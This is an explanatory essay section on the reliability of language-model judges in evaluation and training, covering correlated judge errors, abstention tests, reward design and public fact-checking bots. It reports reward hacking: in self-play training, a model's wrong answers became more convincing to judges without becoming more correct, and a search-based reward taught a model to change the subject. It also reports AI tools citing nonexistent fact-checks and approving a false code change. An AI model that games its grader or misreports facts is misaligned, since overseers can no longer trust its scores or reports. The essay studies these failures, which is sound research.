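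Fame alone does not explain the errors, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but the models made fewer mistakes on those questions. One GPT setting had an error rate of 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular institution, award or field, which can override the detail that determines the correct answer.

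A detector of unfamiliar names would often miss news from after the cutoff. For example, it would not flag the claim that Mark Carney is Canada's prime minister, because both names already appear in an outdated judge's training data. Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize facts that have changed, which seems closer to what such a judge needs, but they tested it on answers, not on verdicts.

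### When several judges agree

Evaluators can also ask several judges and treat disagreement as a sign that none of them can tell. This fails when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

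Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated and used the average, φ, to estimate how many independent votes the *k* judges were worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong in the same way. The task tests reading, and some pairs are open to interpretation, so these figures don't apply directly to factual recall.

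Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true claims based on Wikipedia, then had three small open models judge the claims closed-book. Of 214 false claims with changed numbers that GPT-4o had been able to detect, all three judges accepted the same 34, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. Of 286 claims with changed names, all three accepted only nine, but this was 18 times the number expected.

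When the same judges saw the relevant Wikipedia text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim in either group. Using larger judges did not prevent these errors. Of 190 false scientific claims, the three small models unanimously accepted 10, while three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21.

Zhou and Lin compared several rules for when to show the panel a reference text. The table gives the results for all the claims about numbers.

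| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| References when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| References for every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% |
| References for every claim | 0% | 100% |

Acting on disagreement among the panel's members halved the false acceptances, but every false claim that remained had unanimous support. Checking each accepted claim removed these too, but did not recover the 42% of true claims that the panel had already rejected. A judge of recent or obscure facts can be especially prone to rejecting true claims.

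To reduce the need for references, Zhou and Lin use a labeled sample to decide whether a panel shares errors often enough to require checks. Their results show that this decision can go out of date. The sample indicated that the panel was safe without references on false claims that contradicted themselves, but when the researchers replaced these with claims containing changed numbers, the unchecked panel accepted 42.9% of them. A fresh labeled sample revealed the problem, but evaluators have to know when to collect one. Evaluators who calibrated a panel on old news would face the same difficulty.

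Different types of judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three ordinary language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. In the legal test, however, Demir halved the best language model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed. Requiring agreement can therefore filter out some mistakes, but evaluators need labeled examples to measure how many remain.

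### A test with fictional news

A clean test of whether a model declines to answer needs facts that no model could have learned. For *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 series of news events, with people, organizations and news articles. In one series, the blogger Selvia Renek accuses the company Amber Glaze Delights of hiding where it gets its ingredients, and later questions whether a new certification program is robust enough.

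Models had to use the articles to answer questions with seven options, one of which was "unanswerable". Some questions required facts from two articles. For example, a model might need one article to learn that Renek wrote the first exposé and another to learn what the exposé's author later questioned about the program. The researchers could make the question unanswerable by removing either article. They also wrote questions with a false premise, such as what Renek questioned about the program's cost, and questions that asked for more detail than the articles contained.

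The table shows how often models chose the right option, which is "unanswerable" in the last three columns. Picking at random would give 14%. The GPT-4 Turbo figures come from a sample of 499 questions.

| Model | Two facts, both present | Two facts, evidence missing | False premise | Too much detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 79.8% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.3% | 44.9% | 42.8% | 32.7% |
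| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4% | 41.7% | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 25.3% | 15% | 15% |

Phi-3 mini and Qwen2.5 32B were almost equally good at answering but very different at declining. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the four when the evidence was complete, but worse than both Qwen models when it was not. Glockner and colleagues measure both abilities with the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is zero for a model that always or never declines. Qwen2.5 32B scored highest, at 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.4. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

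The models most often missed gaps in the evidence when the answer remained in the other articles. When the researchers removed only the article identifying Renek as the author of the exposé, the models often still gave the original answer. A judge that made the same mistake would accept a claim because part of it matched the evidence.

Invented events do not rule out guessing. With no articles and no "unanswerable" option, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer out of four for 53.6% of the two-fact questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the wording and suspect that the model finds text written by a similar model easier to predict. On questions about the time between two events, it scored 24.4%, no better than chance, so those questions would make a cleaner test.

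The dataset tests question answering, but researchers could turn its questions into claims for a closed-book judge. The judge should abstain on every claim, because any verdict would be a guess. This test would probably be easier than judging real news, because invented names look unfamiliar, while real news often involves people and organizations that appear in the judge's training data.

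## Training runs that reward a judge's approval

When developers use a judge to train a new model, the judge's mistakes can change how that model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge grades them, and the training software makes the better-graded answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes each answer's grade, subtracts the average for that question's answers, and divides by the standard deviation of their grades.

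Suppose a new model is asked four times who coaches NK Lokomotiva. It gives the correct answer, "Jelavić", twice, "Bilić" once and "I don't know" once. A judge with outdated knowledge scores "Bilić" 1 and the other answers 0. "Bilić" then gets a training signal of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. This makes the model more likely to say "Bilić" and penalizes each correct answer as much as "I don't know".

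### What each error would teach

Many developers also want the model to abstain when it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of 1. With an accurate judge, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows how two hypothetical faulty judges would change this.

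| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Expected reward, model 20% likely to be right | Expected reward, model 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 0% | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Lenient | 80% | 60% | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | −0.60 | −0.10 |

A lenient judge, which accepts false claims, would reward the model for guessing when it is probably wrong, so the model would learn to make things up confidently. If the judge is strict and rejects true claims about recent events or obscure people, the model would learn to leave out claims it would probably get right. These are predictions, because none of the studies below trains a model on true-or-false verdicts about such facts from a judge that can't look them up.

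*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in training, most of them in mathematics and programming. If the errors are random, the average training signal is proportional to J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 0.2 for the lenient judge and 0.5 for the strict one. J is zero for a judge with no information about a fact, so the model can't learn from its verdicts which answer is right. An outdated judge can have a negative J on facts that have changed, and the theory predicts that the model then unlearns right answers.

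Judges' real errors often follow a pattern. In one study in the review, a judge without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers with deliberate faults. When a checker rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and learned almost as well, but later. When a checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the model soon stopped improving. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. How often a checker accepted wrong answers at the start of training did not predict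 how much damage it would do.

These results suggest that accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting right ones, but this may not hold for facts. If a judge rejects a correct sum because of a formatting mark, the model can drop the mark and still give the right sum. If the judge rejects a true statement about a recent event, the model can avoid the penalty only by leaving the statement out, abstaining or saying something false.

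### Self-play that raised approval but not accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own approval. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions, graded them without an answer key, and was trained to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 other questions from the same benchmark, GSM8K, against a key that the judge never saw.

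The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning.

Since the same model wrote and graded the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers to a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but they contained arithmetic errors.

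A control run used the same training method but rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers, although the training never used their verdicts. The table shows the run that Zhou describes as the most conservative of three.

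| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Rewarding the model for approval from all three model families did not prevent inflated grades. The model learned to satisfy all three, and Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%. When Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

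### How large the gap can get

Subtracting the true accuracy θ from the earlier formula for a judge's expected score gives the gap, where a and r are again the rates of false acceptance and false rejection:

(1 − θ)a − θr ≤ 1 − θ

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy can be at most 100% minus the accuracy, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. With a starting accuracy of 20.9%, the limit was 79.1 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a related test, and the gap reached only 8.6 points. The limit caps how inflated the pass rate can get but doesn't predict whether inflation will happen.

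Zhou's evidence comes mainly from mathematics, with some from programming. The one factual test, TruthfulQA, showed no inflation, as the judge's pass rate was 4.1 points below the true score. But the model started at 89.3% on that benchmark, so the judge could have overstated its score by at most 10.7 points. The result is therefore weak evidence about obscure facts, on which models are often wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), for example, Qwen3-8B answered only 20.2% of PopQA questions correctly when it had to guess. A judge could overstate that score by nearly 80 points, but Zhou did not run that experiment.

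### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before it uses the candidate's, and to accept the candidate's answer only if the two match. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate's. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time.

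In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer. Zhou used this version as the training reward in three runs, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge write more. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and could reason before answering.

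The remedy works only if the judge can find the right answer. Qwen3-4B could calculate the answers to GSM8K problems, but a judge can't calculate who coaches NK Lokomotiva. A judge that commits to "Bilić" will reject "Jelavić" and accept "Bilić" from any model with the same outdated information. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate's, the judge's false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of problems, but 80% for one that knows 20% of the facts.

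In an invented example, 30 of 100 answers about obscure people are right. A judge that grades the answers directly accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If the judge must first answer each question itself, its answer is right 20% of the time and happens to match 10% of the wrong answers.

| Method | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong verdicts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
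| Grade the answer shown | 6 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 48 | 0.2 |
| Answer first | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 | 0.1 |

When the judge answers first, it gives fewer wrong verdicts, but false rejections quadruple and J falls by half. Its verdicts are less useful for teaching the model which answers are right, even though the judge looks more accurate.

Zhou did not test this on facts, but finance experiments by Krumdick and colleagues suggest the same, since GPT-4o graded worse when it used its own wrong answers as an answer key. Zhou also found that a small judge became slightly worse at choosing between programs when it committed to a solution first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. But it became more lenient rather than stricter. It had committed to a sketch of an algorithm, which it could not simply match against the program.

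### Rewards based on search results

Search can give the judge facts it never learned. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore, which, like SAFE, checks each claim in an answer against Google results. The reward increased with the share of supported claims, with a bonus if a language model preferred the answer to the original model's. Across six tests, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time.

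Without the bonus, the model made true but less relevant claims. An even higher share of its claims were supported (69.7%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A reward for true claims can therefore teach a model to change the subject when it knows little about an obscure person.

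Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with two other rewards on Qwen3-8B. In the last column, a language model compares the answers with those of another model.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Win rate for general quality |
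|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Language model's quality score, no search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction with web pages | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The quality score comes closest to testing the prediction about false acceptance. Training on it increased the share of wrong claims in long answers by only 3.5 percentage points and slightly reduced wrong answers to short questions. The judge was also grading overall quality rather than the truth of each claim. In one example, its score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale when the researchers corrected a factual error.

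The contradiction-based reward cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Answering "I don't know" also earns the reward, since it contradicts nothing. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and was right on 40.2% of those it answered, up from 22.3%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to about 18%. When it had to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had learned when to abstain rather than new facts.

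### When the search finds nothing

The two search-based rewards treat missing evidence in opposite ways. VeriScore, like SAFE, gives no credit for a claim it can't support, even a true one about an obscure person. The contradiction-based reward accepts a claim unless a web page contradicts it, so a made-up claim about someone with no web presence could receive the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues excluded training questions with fewer than three relevant pages. This makes such cases rarer but leaves out many of the subjects on which models most need training to be cautious.

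*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured VeriScore's errors by having two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Used as a reward, it would withhold credit from many true claims. The study doesn't test whether models learn to leave such claims out.

Amatya and colleagues also tried to reproduce five methods of factuality training, including the one that uses VeriScore, but could not reproduce any of them in full. On a common set of tests with Llama-3.1-8B, none of the methods substantially improved on the original model. They could run only a tenth of the published training for the VeriScore method, so its weak result may not apply to the full version.

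Training on long answers with a version of the VeriScore method made the model much less cautious on 1,000 short questions from SimpleQA, where abstentions fell from 81.2% to 41.4%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but wrong answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4%. An earlier stage of training on example answers accounted for most of the changes in accuracy, so the reward may not be the main cause. The effect on caution also varied by test, since the same model's abstentions on TruthfulQA rose from 10.8% to 36.8%.

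Strict rewards can also make answers less complete. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only when every factual sentence in an answer had support. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and the answers covered less of the information the questions called for. Rewarding coverage alone produced 36.0 factual sentences per answer, but only 9.7% of answers were fully supported. Combining the two rewards with a small one for relevance produced 24.9 factual sentences per answer, with 27.3% of answers fully supported.

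None of these rewards helped Qwen3-4B write biographies from memory. After each version of the training, fewer than 1% of its biographies were fully supported. Wang and colleagues attribute this to facts about the people that the model lacks and the training did not supply.

### Abstentions and hedged answers

*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers often lead models to abstain on every question. When every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same grade, so GRPO gets no training signal from that group. *TruthRL*, however, finds that this kind of three-level reward generally works better than a two-level reward or more complicated designs. The difference may depend on how often the model knows the answer, since abstaining has the highest expected reward on any question the model is less than 50% likely to get right.

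Instead of abstaining, a model can give an answer and say it is unsure, but judges often mark such answers down. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The judges had an answer key, so they did not need to know the facts. The table shows how often they accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

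| Judge | Plain answer | Answer expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Human judges were almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on uncertain ones. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", could make a reply look like a refusal, which may explain part of the drop in the model judges' accuracy. Those models are also old by current standards. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) later tested language-model graders on simulated job interviews, and they also scored hedged answers lower on average than confident ones, at 2.610 against 3.276.

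As a judge, GPT-4o also approved fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, 11.4% compared with 17.9%. A model trained on these verdicts would get more reward for sounding certain, even when it was likely to be wrong. The bias can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time when both gave plain answers, but only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers expressed uncertainty.

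## Fact-checking and review tools in public use

People on X (formerly Twitter) often ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether a post is true by tagging the chatbot in a reply. Grok publishes its verdict in the same conversation. Because these exchanges are public, researchers can study how AI judges behave outside experiments, including on news that is only minutes old.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

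Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests from February to September 2025 that users had sent to Grok and to the X account of Perplexity, an AI search engine. The requests mainly concerned politics, economics and current events, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

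Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share of fact-checking requests, 17.8%, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Their sample covered many languages and left out Perplexity. They also found most replies reached only a small audience, so a wrong verdict may well mislead the person who asked but usually misleads few others. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

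Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a revised version from September 2026, which uses 188 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other (57.9% and 59.3%). But agreement with fact-checkers is a poor measure of accuracy when they disagree with each other on about four posts in ten. Some of the disagreements may be about whether a post is misleading, and others about errors of fact.

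The bots' disagreements give a rough lower limit on their errors. On 13.6% of the posts that both rated, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. If each of those claims was either true or false, one bot was wrong every time, and the two bots' average error rate was at least 6.8%. The true rate could be much higher, since both bots could also make the same mistake.

None of these figures separates recent news from older claims, so they don't show whether the bots did worse on recent events. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) gives more direct evidence of errors on breaking news. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. Estimating how much the newness of the events contributed to these errors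 would require a comparison with similar older claims.

### A verdict within a minute

Grok usually answers before anyone else has checked the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. They compared this with Community Notes, in which X users write corrections and X displays those that other users rate as helpful. On the 968 posts that eventually displayed a note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

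Grok seldom declined to answer. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort its replies. Of the 24,439 posts that received an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to give a verdict on 2.1%. The low rate of declining doesn't prove that Grok was guessing, because some of the mixed verdicts may have expressed doubt and many posts may have been easy to check. But only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, so users had little help in telling a checked verdict from a guess.

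Where Grok gave a true-or-false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Professional fact-checkers mostly cover false claims, and only 8% of a collection of about 116,000 of their verdicts were "true". A test built from such verdicts includes few true claims that a judge could wrongly reject. The table shows the errors of a hypothetical judge that rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones.

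| Errors per 1,000 claims | Claims chosen by fact-checkers (8% true) | Posts that users ask about (50% true) |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 16 | 100 |
| False acceptances | 92 | 50 |

The 51.4% comes from Grok's own verdicts, which could be wrong. To check them, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge the posts in 600 of the requests. Where Perplexity could decide, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgments as the standard, the share of true posts was 50.2%. The overall share therefore seems fairly stable, although the bots disagreed on many individual posts and may have made some of the same mistakes.

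### Errors that Full Fact recorded

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots in February 2026 on claims it was checking. Shortly before publishing an article about a claim, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about it, and they asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

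Most of the errors in Full Fact's test were false acceptances. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, called a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window real. But Full Fact, like other fact-checkers, mostly investigates false claims, so its test offered few chances for false rejection. It still recorded a few false rejections, including one when Grok was asked again about a claim that Britain had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Grok corrected an earlier mistake but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. It cited Full Fact's articles in some of its other corrections, so it had access to the web in at least part of the test.

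Full Fact doesn't give the number of correct answers, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had tested the models through an API, which is meant for software developers, rather than through the ordinary apps. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. By then, however, Full Fact had probably published articles on many of the claims, which would have made them much easier to check. Models also don't always do worse through an API. Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

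### True news that AI tools denied

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Just before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free, default versions of the first three, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it probably came from misinformation.

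Both chatbots rejected the true claim that the question rested on, though neither was grading an answer. *Wired* blamed the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the ChatGPT model it used. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, disputes this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). The center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concluded that ChatGPT first failed because it didn't use its search tool.

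Perplexity's spokesperson gave *Wired* a different explanation, saying the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it. If the question was flagged because it was surprising, the system did less to check the news for the same reason. A judge that decides when to search could fail the same way.

In another case, a source misled Grok when users asked it to verify MSNBC footage of the October 2025 "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Grok answered that the footage dated from 2017 and cited "multiple fact-checks" and a Community Note. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* found that the fact-checks did not exist. The note was only a proposal that had not passed review, and it contained no evidence for the date. CJR reports that NewsGuard and the BBC both confirmed that the footage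 was recent, and Grok gave the right year two days later. Grok evidently had access to material on X, but it treated an unreviewed note as an established correction.

Code-review tools act as graders when they judge whether a proposed change to a program is sound, and they can make similar mistakes about new software. In March 2026, *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version* (justin808, 2026) proposed replacing version 6 of a component called actions/checkout with version 4, because version 6 "does not exist". Three AI tools, Cursor Bugbot, Greptile and Claude, repeated this false claim in their comments. Greptile gave the change its top confidence score, 5 out of 5, and Claude approved it. The developer then merged the change.

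But version 6 did exist. A copy of GitHub's *actions/checkout* repository from December 29, 2025 contained version 6.0.0, and Relax-and-Recover's *#3559 PR merged* (2026) records another project's upgrade from version 5.0.1 to 6.0.2 in February. Greptile's claim that version 4 was the latest was therefore also wrong.

The tools may have copied the false claim from the developer's description rather than drawn on outdated knowledge. In that case, they wrongly accepted a claim that a single search could have disproved. The public discussion doesn't show whether any of the tools could search. The mistake probably did little harm, since the project's other workflows already used version 4.

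These cases show that such errors happen in real use, with and without a search, but not how often. People publicize striking mistakes and rarely record the correct verdicts around them. The number of verdicts is also very large. GitHub's review tool, Copilot, which was not one of the three in this case, had completed 60 million reviews when GitHub published *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Even thousands of documented errors could mean a very low error rate, or a high one that nobody had noticed.

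### An evaluation tool with a searching judge

Developers who test their own AI products can give the judge a search tool. Promptfoo, a program for running such tests, has a feature called search-rubric for this purpose. Its co-founder D'Angelo, in *Real-Time Fact Checking for LLM Outputs*, describes the procedure:

1. The developer writes a rubric, which is a short description of what a correct answer must contain.
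2. The product under test answers a question.
3. A separate model with web search reads the answer and the rubric. Its instructions tell it to search when the rubric concerns current prices, the latest software versions, news or other facts that change.
4. The judge returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason. The developer can require a minimum score.

If no model with search is available, the program stops with an error instead of running a closed-book judge without warning. D'Angelo recommends the feature only for facts that change, because it typically adds two to five seconds per check and costs about $5 to $35 per 1,000 searches, on top of the judge model.

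The wording of the rubric determines how much the judge has to find out. One of D'Angelo's rubrics requires the answer to name Satya Nadella as Microsoft's current chief executive. This gives the judge the answer, but it will be wrong once somebody else takes the job. Another requires the answer to name a current long-term-support version of Node.js, a widely used programming tool. That rubric doesn't go out of date, but the judge has to look up the version correctly.

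One remaining weakness is that the judge still decides whether to search, as ChatGPT did in the Maduro case. D'Angelo also warns that search results can be wrong or ambiguous. To save money, developers can store verdicts and reuse them in later runs, but a stored verdict on a share price may soon be out of date. D'Angelo gives no error rates for the judge, so developers would have to measure them on answers they have checked themselves.

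The pass-or-fail format also has no "cannot verify" option, so a low score, like SAFE's "unsupported" label, can mean either that web sources contradict the answer or that the search found nothing. The product under test fails if it replies that it has no access to current prices. Failing that reply makes sense for an app that is supposed to display prices, but in a comparison of models it would reward guessing, as plain accuracy scoring does.

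### Leaving out "unknown", or allowing it

Some evaluators deliberately leave out this option. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, measured how often five leading models with web search disagreed about 1,000 claims from Lenz's users. Each model had to choose "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False" for each claim and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

Lenz gives two main reasons for not offering "Abstain": models differ in how readily they decline, so one model's refusal is hard to compare with another's verdict, and a user who gets an abstention still has no result. The first reason is sound for a study that compares verdicts. The second is weaker when a claim is very new or obscure, since learning that a model could not confirm it may stop the user from relying on a guess. "Mixed" is no substitute, because Lenz uses it for claims with both accurate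 and inaccurate parts. A model that found no evidence can show this only through its confidence rating, which users may overlook and which can be high even when the model is wrong.

*Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a three-month field test in which an AI system wrote 1,614 Community Notes on 1,597 posts, and X users rated them alongside notes by people. Under the system's search instructions, printed in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the model must look for sources that either refute or confirm the post, and return an empty result if it can't find enough evidence. The model therefore doesn't have to call every post true or false, but it still has to recognize when the evidence is insufficient.
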